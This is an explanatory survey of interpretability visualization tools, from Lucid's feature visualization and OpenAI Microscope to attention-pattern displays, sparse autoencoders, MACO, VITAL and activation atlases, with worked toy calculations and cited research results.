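# Visualization interfaces for neural network internals, from Lucid to CircuitsVis

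## What does an interface show when it displays a network's internals?

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose settings, called weights, are learned from data rather than set by a programmer. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it, but the numbers have no labels. In the field of interpretability, researchers try to work out what the numbers do, often using software and interactive web articles that turn them into pictures, coloured text, maps or diagrams. The older tools mostly deal with networks that classify photographs, and the newer ones with language models.

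### Units and activations in an image classifier

An image classifier takes the red, green and blue values of every pixel and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "Labrador retriever". It computes these probabilities through a series of layers made of neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on Google's classifier InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), describes how neurons compute their outputs. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by its weights and adds up the results, then passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. The number a neuron outputs for a given image is its activation.

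In these networks the same detector runs at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) therefore presents a layer's activations as a cube. Two dimensions give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel, which identifies the detector. A unit is any component whose activation one can measure. In an image classifier, it may be one cell of the cube (a single neuron) or a whole channel. A layer with 14 by 14 positions and 500 channels produces 98,000 activations for one photograph.

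The cube holds 98,000 numbers, too many to read, so an interface has to show slices of it. Fixing the channel gives a heat map of where in the photograph one detector fired. This might show where a floppy-ear detector was active, but not what else fired there. Fixing the position gives a list of everything the layer detected at that spot, but not where else in the photograph those detectors fired.

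### Tokens, heads and the attention pattern

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token has its own vector (a list of numbers), and every layer adds another vector to it. MLP layers, which consist of ordinary neurons and process each token separately, alternate with attention layers, which move information from one token to another. Each attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel.

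Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out what a head computes. Write $x_i$ for the vector of token $i$. The head multiplies it by one weight matrix to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and by another to get a key, $k_i = W_K x_i$. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key is a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

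$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}$$

Most implementations first divide the scores by a constant. The sum runs only over token $i$ and the tokens before it, because a language model predicts text from left to right. The table of all the $A_{ij}$ is the attention pattern. Suppose that in some head, the token "down" in "The cat sat down" has scores of 0, 3, 1 and 0 against "The", "cat", "sat" and itself. The exponentials are 1, 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 24.8, so the weights are 0.04, 0.81, 0.11 and 0.04, and "down" attends mostly to "cat".

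The information "down" receives from "cat" depends on a separate computation. The head computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ for each token, mixes these vectors according to the attention weights, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and multiplies the mixture by an output matrix $W_O$ before adding it to the vector of token $i$. The head can therefore be split into a QK circuit, built from $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which determines where it attends, and an OV circuit, built from $W_O$ and $W_V$, which determines what it copies from there.

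Because a head computes where to attend separately from what to output, it can make errors that its attention pattern doesn't show. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with a single attention layer and found heads that raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The head attends back to "keep" in both cases, and the OV circuit's output depends only on that token, so the same head must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They found many such errors by reading the weights. This method involves a lot of data, though, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the full OV table for one head has some 2.5 billion entries.

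### Features, polysemantic units and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Olah and colleagues defined it more cleanly as a function that assigns one number to each input. They also claimed that features correspond to directions in a layer, meaning weighted combinations of its neurons, but called this claim speculative. A single neuron is the simplest direction. Their most detailed example is a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation.

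Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no shared property among them. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. This does little harm as long as the features rarely occur together. Polysemantic units make network diagrams much harder to interpret, because if one neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single line between them stands for 25 possible connections. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) keeps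 the neuron as the unit of analysis and sorts its activations into separate clusters of meaning, each with its own explanation.

Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons instead, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

A sparse autoencoder approximates a vector of activations $x$ as $b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$, where each $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total of the $f_i$, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. *Towards Monosemanticity* describes training autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. The run it examines most closely produced 4,096 features,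 most of which were easier to name than the neurons. But the reconstruction is approximate, and the paper reports finding no satisfactory single measure of whether an autoencoder was working. A page that displays one of these features displays the output of the autoencoder, a second network trained on the language model's activations.

### Three choices behind every picture

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues proposed a grammar for such interfaces. Each element of an interface has some content, such as activations, and a style of presentation. The content may also pass through operations such as filtering. The designer therefore chooses which quantity to measure, which values to keep, and how to draw them. The four-token sentence is short enough to show all three choices. Below is a made-up attention pattern for the whole sentence, in which each row is a token that receives information and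 each column is a token that supplies it.

| | The | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **cat** | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| **sat** | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0 |
| **down** | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

*What to measure.* The table holds attention weights, which come from the QK circuit alone. Suppose the vectors that the OV circuit would copy from the four tokens have lengths 12, 0.4, 2 and 1. Multiplying the bottom row by these lengths gives the amounts that reach "down", which are 0.48, 0.32, 0.22 and 0.04. "The" now ranks first and "cat" second. Both rankings are correct, but the first measures attention and the second measures how much is copied. Image tools involve a similar choice. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues display activations in some interfaces and attribution in others. Attribution estimates a unit's effect on the output by multiplying its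 activation by the rate at which the output rises with that activation.

The toy table's 16 cells need no filtering, but a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, run on one 1,000-token text, has about 72 million attention weights that the left-to-right rule doesn't force to zero. A common remedy is to keep only the largest value for each token, but the result depends on whether that value comes from the token's row or its column. In the toy table, the row maximums are 1.00, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.81, which make "down" look like one of the most active tokens, while the column maximums are 1.00, 0.81, 0.24 and 0.04, which make it almost disappear. Many tools also filter inputs, showing a unit only through its top-activating examples, the texts or images in a dataset that activate it most strongly, and leaving out every weaker response.

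The same numbers could be drawn as a shaded grid, lines of varying thickness between words, or a sentence with coloured backgrounds. In a shaded grid, the darkest cell would be the top left one, where "The" attends to itself with weight 1.00. That cell is uninformative because the first token can attend only to itself, so every head in every model of this kind has a 1.00 there. A linear colour scale would also make 0.11 and 0.04 look equally pale, though one is nearly three times the other. Drawings for image classifiers can be more elaborate. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues replace a channel's number with a feature visualization, an image optimized to make the unit fire strongly. They argue that a picture of a drooping ear loses less than the words "floppy ear".

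### Forming a hypothesis and confirming one

The toy table might suggest that this head links verbs and adverbs to their subject. It is a good reason to consider that hypothesis but very weak evidence that it is true, because a single sentence also fits many other rules, such as "attend to the second token".

The main complaint about the field in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) is that a striking graphic produces a feeling of understanding whether or not it represents the network faithfully. The worst case they cite is saliency maps, heat maps meant to mark the pixels behind a classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that many methods produced nearly the same map after all the network's weights were reset to random values. Leavitt and Morcos accept the use of intuition and pictures, but they want researchers to turn the intuition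 into a falsifiable claim and test it, with another method if necessary.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses unit 143 of a middle layer in GoogLeNet to show how much additional images can change a first guess about what a unit detects. A single optimized image has eyes and downward curves, so a viewer would reasonably conclude that the unit detects the tops of dog heads. Among several images optimized to differ from one another, some have no eyes and one has upward curves, which makes fur texture a better guess. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this guess, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture happened to resemble dog fur.

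A stronger way to check a description of what a neuron detects is to generate new images that fit the description and measure how reliably the neuron fires. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for neuron 162, near the end of a small image classifier. From the photographs that activated it most, they derived two descriptions, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The neuron fired at a rate of 98 percent on generated images of curly coats and 26 percent on those of beards. Both descriptions came from the same top photographs, and nothing in those photographs indicated which one was wrong. Across a larger classifier, descriptions from their method reached an average rate of 86 percent, against 58 percent for the best earlier method they tried. Some of that gap is presumably because their method discards descriptions that fail this test.

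The other standard check is an intervention, which means changing an input or an internal value and measuring what happens to the output. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) guessed from attention patterns that one head of Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model, attends to the odd item out in a group. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country when one of the five was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" in a real text about a trip to Zambia, one puzzling attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Even so, many examples in ordinary text didn't clearly fit the rule, and they concluded that they had isolated only part of what the head does. An intervention can confirm only the specific claim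 it tests, which is often narrower than what the picture suggested.

Olah and colleagues went further than most, giving seven arguments that their units detect curves. Two rely on inspecting optimized images and photographs from the dataset. Two more vary the input, using synthetic curves and rotated photographs. The last three concern the network's connections. The weights feeding the units implement a method for detecting curves, later units use the curve detectors to detect circles and spirals, and a version with every weight set by hand behaves much like the original. They also treat the optimized image as evidence on its own, since everything in it is there because it made the unit fire. That seems right, but the image shows only one thing that can make the unit fire, not what else does.

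### The main tools, 2015 to 2026

- 2015: Google researchers make hallucinatory images with a classifier and soon release the code as DeepDream, as Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) recall in a Google blog post.
- 2018: Lucid, Google's library for feature visualization, supplies the images for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.
- 2019: BertViz draws a transformer's attention as lines between words.
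- 2020: OpenAI Microscope puts pictures of the units in several vision models online, and Google's Language Interpretability Tool offers a debugger for text models.
- 2021: Anthropic's PySvelte brings interactive web graphics into Python notebooks, a job that CircuitsVis later takes over.
- 2023: Bricken and colleagues publish browsable pages for every feature in their dictionaries.
- 2025: circuit-tracer draws a language model's computation as a graph of features, which users can explore on the website Neuronpedia.
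- 2026: HeadVis displays how a single attention head behaves across a whole dataset.

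## How does Lucid make a picture of what a neuron responds to?

Lucid uses activation maximization, which starts from faint random noise and repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels to increase a chosen unit's activation. After a few hundred or a few thousand changes, the image contains whatever raised the activation, such as fur texture or the front of a car. *Feature Visualization* credits Erhan and colleagues with the core idea, in 2009. Much of the work since then has gone into making the images understandable.

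### Gradient ascent on two pixels

Write $f(x)$ for the activation of a unit on an image $x$. The method looks for the image with the highest activation:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x)$$

The search needs some limit on the image $x$, because otherwise many units would respond ever more strongly to ever brighter images. For example, suppose a unit computes $f(x) = w \cdot x$ on a two-pixel image, with weights $w = (3, 4)$ and $x$ kept at length 1. At the starting image $(1, 0)$, the activation is 3. The gradient, which is the direction in which $f$ rises fastest, is $(3, 4)$. A step of size 0.5 adds half the gradient to the image and gives $(2.5, 2)$. Dividing by its length, about 3.2, gives about $(0.78, 0.62)$, where the activation is about 4.84. Another step reaches about $(0.66, 0.75)$, with an activation of about 4.99, and further steps approach $(0.6, 0.8)$, where the activation is 5. This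 is the highest activation for any image of length 1, because the image is a scaled copy of the weights.

A neuron deep in a classifier takes its inputs from other neurons, so it has no pixel weights to copy. Backpropagation, which training uses to compute how each weight affects the error, can also compute how each pixel affects the neuron's activation. This gradient changes as the image changes, because earlier neurons switch on and off. The activation also has many local peaks, so the final image depends on where the search starts and which route it takes.

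### Why the plain method produces noise

When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran plain gradient ascent on GoogLeNet, they got images full of fine, meaningless noise that activated the neurons strongly. Tuning the step size didn't help. Running it longer tended to bring out some of what the neurons detect, but the noise still dominated.

An image has so many pixels that tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in activation. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a unit's gradient is either 0.01 or −0.01 at each of them, in no visible order, then changing every value by 0.01 in the matching direction, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be almost invisible but would raise the activation by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. Adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier, exploit the same kind of sensitivity, and *Feature Visualization*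 suggests that the two phenomena are closely related.

The network's architecture also contributes to the noise. Many layers shrink the image by moving a detector two pixels at a time. A detector three pixels wide then covers every second pixel twice and the pixels in between once, so the gradient is larger at some pixels than at their neighbours. Pooling layers, which typically keep only the strongest response in each small block, have a similar effect. Each of these layers adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient, and gradient ascent copies it into the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think this is an important part of the explanation but say they don't fully understand the noise.

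### Three remedies for the noise

The most direct way to reduce noise is a frequency penalty, which means maximizing $f(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $R$ measures how noisy the image is and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for $R$ is total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 5, while 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. The second row is a clean edge, so total variation penalizes real edges too, though less than noise. Blurring the image after every step has the same drawback. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, helps slightly.

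Another remedy is to shift, rotate or resize the image at random before each step, which amounts to maximizing the average activation over many slightly different versions of it. Moving a checkerboard of one-pixel squares sideways by one pixel swaps its light and dark squares, so it tends to lose the activation it gained in the previous position. Fur looks much the same after such a shift, so it tends to keep its activation. For most of its images, *Feature Visualization* padded the image by 16 pixels at each step, shifted it by up to 16, rescaled it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 and cropped the padding.

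Transformations lower the activation considerably. Lucid's tutorial visualizes one channel of GoogLeNet several times, and the score after 512 steps is 2,420 without transformations, 1,853 with shifts of up to 2 pixels, and 1,196 with a full set. These are single runs, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but the drop is what one would expect. The noisy image made without transformations activates the unit more, but researchers reject it because they want to know how the unit behaves on something like a photograph.

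*A decorrelated Fourier basis.* The last remedy changes the variables. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that vary slowly across the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Lucid can adjust the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(s \odot z)$$

Here $z$ holds the numbers that gradient ascent changes, $s$ is a fixed scale for each wave, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$, the inverse Fourier transform, adds up the waves to make an image. Photographs have much more energy in broad waves than in fine ones, so $s$ is larger for the broad ones. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also measured the correlation between colours in the training images, and a similar change of variables removes it.

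In the two-pixel example, let $a$ be the average of the pixels and $d$ half their difference, so that $x = (a + d,\ a - d)$ and $f = 7a - d$. Ordinary gradient ascent moves $a$ seven times as far as $d$ in each step. If we instead adjust a new variable $d'$, with $d = d'/2$, then $f = 7a - d'/2$. Each step moves $d'$ half as far as it moved $d$ before, and $d$ moves half as far as $d'$. So $a$ now moves 28 times as far as $d$, though the best image is still $(0.6, 0.8)$. The search still ends there if there is only one peak, but with many peaks it may climb a different one.

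In Lucid's tutorial, another GoogLeNet channel reached an activation of 809 after 512 steps on pixels and 1,191 after 512 steps in the decorrelated Fourier basis. The Fourier basis therefore raised the activation, unlike the transformations, which lowered it. It is unclear whether the basis only speeds up the search. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that ordinary gradient descent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that gradient descent was merely slow. But the Fourier basis also seemed to reduce the grain when every other remedy was turned off. They chose to combine it with the transformations and run 2,560 steps.

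A stronger alternative is to search only among images that a generative model can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures but makes it hard to tell which details come from the classifier and which from the generator.

### Choosing what to maximize

The neuron objective maximizes one detector at one position in the image. The channel objective maximizes the same detector at all positions together, so its pictures tend to fill with repetitions of the pattern. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the channel objective for most of their images.

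One can also maximize a whole layer, as DeepDream does. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) described the technique on Google's research blog in June 2015, and *DeepDream* (2015) announced the release of the code two weeks later. The program usually starts from a photograph and increases the sum of the squares of a layer's activations. The gradient of $a^2$ is $2a$, so an activation of 4 gets four times the push of an activation of 1. A cloud that faintly activates a dog detector therefore becomes more and more like a dog. The results made DeepDream popular with artists, but they reveal little about any particular unit.

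To visualize a whole class, such as "Labrador retriever", one can optimize the image to raise either the probability that the classifier outputs or the logit, the raw score from which it computes that probability. Optimizing logits gave better images. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the scores of the other classes, though Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say it is also possible that probabilities are harder to optimize.

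One image can show only one of the things a unit responds to, so they also optimized several images together with a diversity term. For each image $a$, they computed a table $G_a$ recording how strongly every pair of channels in a layer fires at the same positions, which is a rough description of the image's style. Let $g_a$ be the entries of $G_a$ written out as one long list and scaled to length 1. The dot product of two such lists measures how similar the images' styles are, and the diversity term is the negative of these products, added up over all pairs of images:

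$$D = -\sum_{a \neq b} g_a \cdot g_b$$

Maximizing a diversity term along with the activation makes the generated images differ more from one another. For a unit that responds to balls, this produced images of several types of ball. The term can also introduce irrelevant details, such as eyes, because they make the images different.

Objectives can be added together. Adding the objectives for a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron produced a black and white mosaic. Random combinations of neurons sometimes gave meaningful pictures, but less often than single neurons did.

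### Lucid and its successors

Google released Lucid in March 2018, building on Mordvintsev's earlier code. The library keeps the objective, the transformations and the parameterization (pixels or waves) separate, so a user can change one without changing the others. A single call, `render_vis(model, "mixed4a_pre_relu:476")`, produces a picture of channel 476 with default settings. Version 0.3 has a "model zoo" of 27 vision models with the same interface, so the same call works on any of them given a layer name. Google also published notebooks that ran in a browser and reproduced the images in its articles, and these notebooks probably did as much for Lucid's popularity as the code did.

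According to its README, Lucid doesn't support TensorFlow 2, the later version of Google's machine-learning framework, and its volunteer maintainers can't offer much technical support. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the last change as February 2023 and the repository as archived.

Lim Swee Kiat ported Lucid to PyTorch under the name Lucent, and Tom Lieberum later wrote documentation and developed it further. Lucent kept Lucid's structure, including `render_vis`. A programmer who forked Lucent to repair it reports that the original no longer runs with the default libraries in Google's Colab notebooks, though Ecosyste.ms recorded a change to the original as late as March 2025. Another package, Luna, was inspired by Lucid and is built on TensorFlow 2.

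Lucid's method has outlasted the library itself. *SALVE* (2025) uses penalties on total variation and large pixel values, together with random transformations, to visualize the features of a sparse autoencoder. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applies gradient ascent to a model that predicts brain-scan responses. This is an unusually good test of the method because neuroscientists already know roughly what the brain regions respond to. The optimized images grew larger in scale and more complex from early visual area V1 to V4, as expected. For a region that responds to faces, they raised the predicted response to about four times that of a real face photograph. So even when the method finds the right subject, its images can exaggerate that subject beyond what any photograph would show.

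### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

The Fourier method stops working well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) made images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a vision transformer, a classifier that uses attention in place of sliding detectors. The images had far more energy in fine waves than photographs do, which the researchers didn't see in older networks such as VGG. They argue that boosting the broad waves only slows the growth of the fine ones, which still appear in the image when the network is deep enough.

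Their method, MACO, removes that possibility. Every wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which says where its peaks fall. MACO sets each magnitude to its average over natural images and lets gradient ascent change only the phases:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\, e^{i\varphi}), \qquad r \text{ fixed}, \quad \varphi \text{ optimized}$$

This works because people recognize objects mainly by phase. An edge appears where the peaks of many waves line up, so shifting the waves is enough to draw shapes. MACO needs no penalty and only two random transformations, a crop and added noise.

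Fel and colleagues tested whether six other classifiers could recognize images they had made from three networks. Depending on the pair of networks, accuracy was between 48 and 97 percent for MACO and between 20 and 64 percent for the Fourier method. In an experiment with 174 people, MACO images also helped participants predict a unit's behaviour better than Fourier images did. But when Fel and colleagues removed the crop, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas, the class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7 while the images became less like real ones, which is the same trade-off as in Lucid's tutorial.

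Fixing the magnitudes also prevents MACO from accurately showing some features that a neuron responds to. If a classifier relies on a fine texture that photographs rarely contain, MACO can't draw that texture at full strength. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to expose a spurious feature. MACO has nonetheless become a standard component. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), for example, uses it to visualize the neurons behind a classifier's decision.

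### Aiming for typical images instead of extreme ones

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a new image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of reference photographs, instead of maximizing the activation. For a class, the references are random training images of that class. For an inner neuron, they are the image patches that activate it most.

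The method compares activations by rank, pairing the smallest in the new image with the smallest in a photograph, and so on up to the largest. If a channel's activations at three positions are 5, 1 and 9 in the new image and 2, 7 and 4 in the photograph, the targets for the new image are 4, 2 and 7. The loss is the mean squared difference, (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. An image that repeats one pattern everywhere has too many high activations, so its loss is high. For inner neurons, Görgün and colleagues also weight each activation by its estimated contribution to the target neuron. Without this weighting, the picture for a neuron that detects beaks might include grass, because birds often stand on grass.

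The main comparison used ImageNet classes. For ResNet50, a widely used classifier, it measured how often the network assigned an image to the class it was made for, and how often CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text, did the same. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses statistics of real images.

| Images | Recognized by ResNet50 | Recognized by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
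| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | not measured | 69.1% |

MACO's result is hard to reconcile with the earlier one, in which other classifiers recognized at least 82 percent of the MACO images from a related network, ResNetV2. The two teams used different networks and image sizes, and perhaps other different settings. Each team's benchmark favours its own method, and the gap suggests that the choice of settings matters a great deal. VITAL's advantage with CLIP is large enough that I expect most of it would remain under other settings. But an obvious source of that advantage is that VITAL uses photographs of the class as its target, so it is less surprising that its images resemble the class. VITAL is also unlikely to show a unit's response to something missing from those photographs.

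Other recent methods use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. *DEXTER* (2025) describes a search for a text prompt that makes the image generator Stable Diffusion produce pictures that activate the chosen neurons. This limits it to what a prompt can express. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid prompts by adding the gradient of the unit's activation to every denoising step. They aim to sample images from this distribution:

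$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is how likely an image is under the diffusion model, $s(x)$ is the unit's activation, and $\beta$ sets how much the activation counts. Suppose the only two images are a common one with probability 0.9 and activation 1, and a rare one with probability 0.1 and activation 3. With $\beta = 1$, the rare image's probability rises to 0.45, and with $\beta = 2$ to 0.86. As $\beta$ grows further, nearly all the probability goes to the image with the highest activation. Zhou and colleagues argue that ordinary activation maximization is this extreme case, with a handmade penalty in place of a model of real images, and that its results are therefore bound to be atypical.

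Zhou and colleagues tested the method on sparse-autoencoder features from the vision model DINOv3, adjusting each method they compared so that its images reached similar activations. Four people and two AI models rated sets of images for 100 features from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced them. The human ratings averaged 2.92 for the new method, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which also optimizes prompts. The raters judged how clearly each set conveyed a shared idea, and there was no independent record of what the features detect, so a clear but wrong picture could have scored well. Zhou and colleagues warn that a prior built from natural images can miss unnatural patterns that matter to the model. Their method is also slower and uses more memory than competing optimization methods.

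## What did browsable catalogues of vision models make possible?

Lucid generates a picture of a unit when a user requests it, so the user has to wait. In April 2020, OpenAI launched Microscope, a website of pictures generated in advance. OpenAI described it as covering every significant layer and neuron of eight vision models, though the same announcement later gives the number as nine. The models included AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet v2. VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* that the collection contained millions of images.

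Visitors to Microscope chose a location and a technique (InfoQ, 2020). The location was a layer or one of the hundreds of units inside it. Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) listed four techniques. Feature visualizations and DeepDream images came from the methods in the previous section. Dataset examples were the crops of training images that activated a unit most strongly. Synthetic tuning curves, which OpenAI borrowed from neuroscience, plotted a unit's response to a family of artificial test patterns. Some techniques worked only at one level, so a visitor could get a feature visualization for a unit but not for the layer containing it.

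### A link for every neuron

OpenAI's example of a claim that Microscope helps readers check is that unit 4c:447 in InceptionV1 detects cars and is built from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237. Previously, a sceptical reader had to load the right copy of the model and generate three sets of pictures. With Microscope, the reader could open three links instead. The links also made clear which version of InceptionV1 the claim was about, which had been confusing because at least five were in circulation.

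OpenAI said that the site cut the time it takes to look at a neuron from minutes to seconds. The speed matters most to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for. At two minutes per neuron, going through a layer of 500 takes almost 17 hours, while at five seconds it takes about 40 minutes. OpenAI credits this speed with helping its researchers notice unexpected units such as high-low frequency detectors. The site also saved other groups the hundreds of GPU hours it can take to visualize whole models.

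A reader can confirm only part of the claim about cars from the three links. The pictures show whether the units look like detectors of cars, wheels and windows. Whether the car unit is built from the other two depends on the weights between them, which a picture of a single unit doesn't show.

In 2021, OpenAI added every neuron of a version of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to its Microscope catalogue. *Multimodal neurons* describes one neuron that responds to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another, number 1330, responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$". This observation led to an experiment in which the researchers made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by making the neuron fire.

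The CLIP work also showed that any catalogue arranged by neuron can miss things the model is able to do. The researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognize that a personal photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes even which neighbourhood. They looked for a San Francisco neuron but found none, and they couldn't break the concept down into neurons for things like "California" and "city". They concluded that the information probably lies in a direction across many neurons, or in something more complicated.

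### Joining the pictures to a prediction

A visitor can't learn from a unit's general page whether the unit mattered for a particular photograph. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already addressed this in 2018 with interfaces that combined feature visualizations with activations and attribution. The simplest, the semantic dictionary, ranks the channels at one position in a photograph by activation and shows each channel's feature visualization.

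Another display makes one image from all the activations at each position, producing a mosaic of what the layer detected across the photograph. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues scaled each tile by the overall strength of the activations there, because otherwise a position where the layer detected almost nothing would look as vivid as the rest.

Attribution then connects the channels to the output. One of their interfaces compares the evidence for "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat" in a photograph of a puppy and a kitten. The made-up numbers below illustrate such a comparison. Each contribution is the channel's activation times the rate for that class.

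| Channel | Activation | Rate for Labrador | Rate for tiger cat | Contribution to Labrador | Contribution to tiger cat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 5 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Fur | 20 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

The fur channel is four times as active as the floppy-ear channel, so it would come first in a semantic dictionary. But because it supports both classes almost equally, it explains very little about why the network scored one class higher than the other.

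Even a single layer has hundreds of channels, too many to inspect for every photograph. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues therefore grouped them with non-negative matrix factorization. This method takes a table of activations, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximates it with a few groups. Each group combines a map of positions with a mixture of channels. For a layer with 196 positions and 500 channels, six groups need 6 × (196 + 500) = 4,176 numbers instead of 98,000. But the groups describe only one photograph, so each new photograph needs its own.

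The attribution scores are the weakest part of these displays. They assume that each channel's effect on the output is linear, which can be badly wrong. Suppose a class score is the product of two activations, both equal to 2, so the score is 4. The gradient for each activation is 2, so each gets a contribution of 2 × 2 = 4, and the total of 8 is twice the actual score. The researchers also altered the gradient for their maps of positions, because GoogLeNet's pooling layers made the real one too noisy to display. They acknowledged that many attribution methods seem unreliable, but thought attribution between neighbouring layers was well founded because the computation there is nearly linear. From experience, they also judged scores for high-level features to be more consistent than scores for pixels.

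### From one photograph to a million

These displays explain one photograph at a time. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) produced a single map of what a layer of InceptionV1 detects across a large dataset. They built it in four steps:

1. Run a million random training images through the network and record the activations at one random position in each, avoiding the edges. This gives a million vectors of perhaps 512 numbers.
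2. Lay the vectors out in two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to place similar vectors close together.
3. Draw a grid over the layout and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Make a feature visualization of each average, and label it with the class that the cell's activations support most on average.

The last step needs a slightly different objective from Lucid's usual one. If $v$ is the average for a cell and $h$ is the vector that the image currently produces, maximizing the dot product $h \cdot v$ would reward a large $h$ even if it pointed in the wrong direction. The atlas multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

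$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert)^n} = (h \cdot v)\cos^n\theta$$

If $v = (1, 0)$, an image with $h = (5, 5)$ has a dot product of 5 and ranks above one with $h = (4, 0)$, which has a dot product of 4, even though half of the first image's activity is in a neuron that the average doesn't use. With $n = 1$, the scores become about 3.5 and 4, so the second image ranks higher.

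In the atlas for a middle layer, animal heads fill one corner and give way further down to fur, then legs, then bare ground, and finally beaches and water. Text, people and fruit have their own regions. Sand and water are separate in this layer, and both support the class "sandbar", while in a late layer they merge into a single icon. In a layer between these two, windows, cranes and water all support "fireboat", but the windows support "streetcar" even more strongly.

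### Patches that change the answer

Carter and colleagues also used atlases to compare pairs of similar classes, arranging icons from left to right by how much more they supported one class than the other. In the comparison of "snorkel" and "scuba diver", a round, shiny, metallic icon on the scuba diver side was most strongly associated with "steam locomotive". The network seemed to be using its locomotive detectors to find air tanks. In the comparison of "grey whale" and "great white shark", an icon on the shark side seemed to combine the red stitching of a baseball with a shark's teeth and pink mouth.

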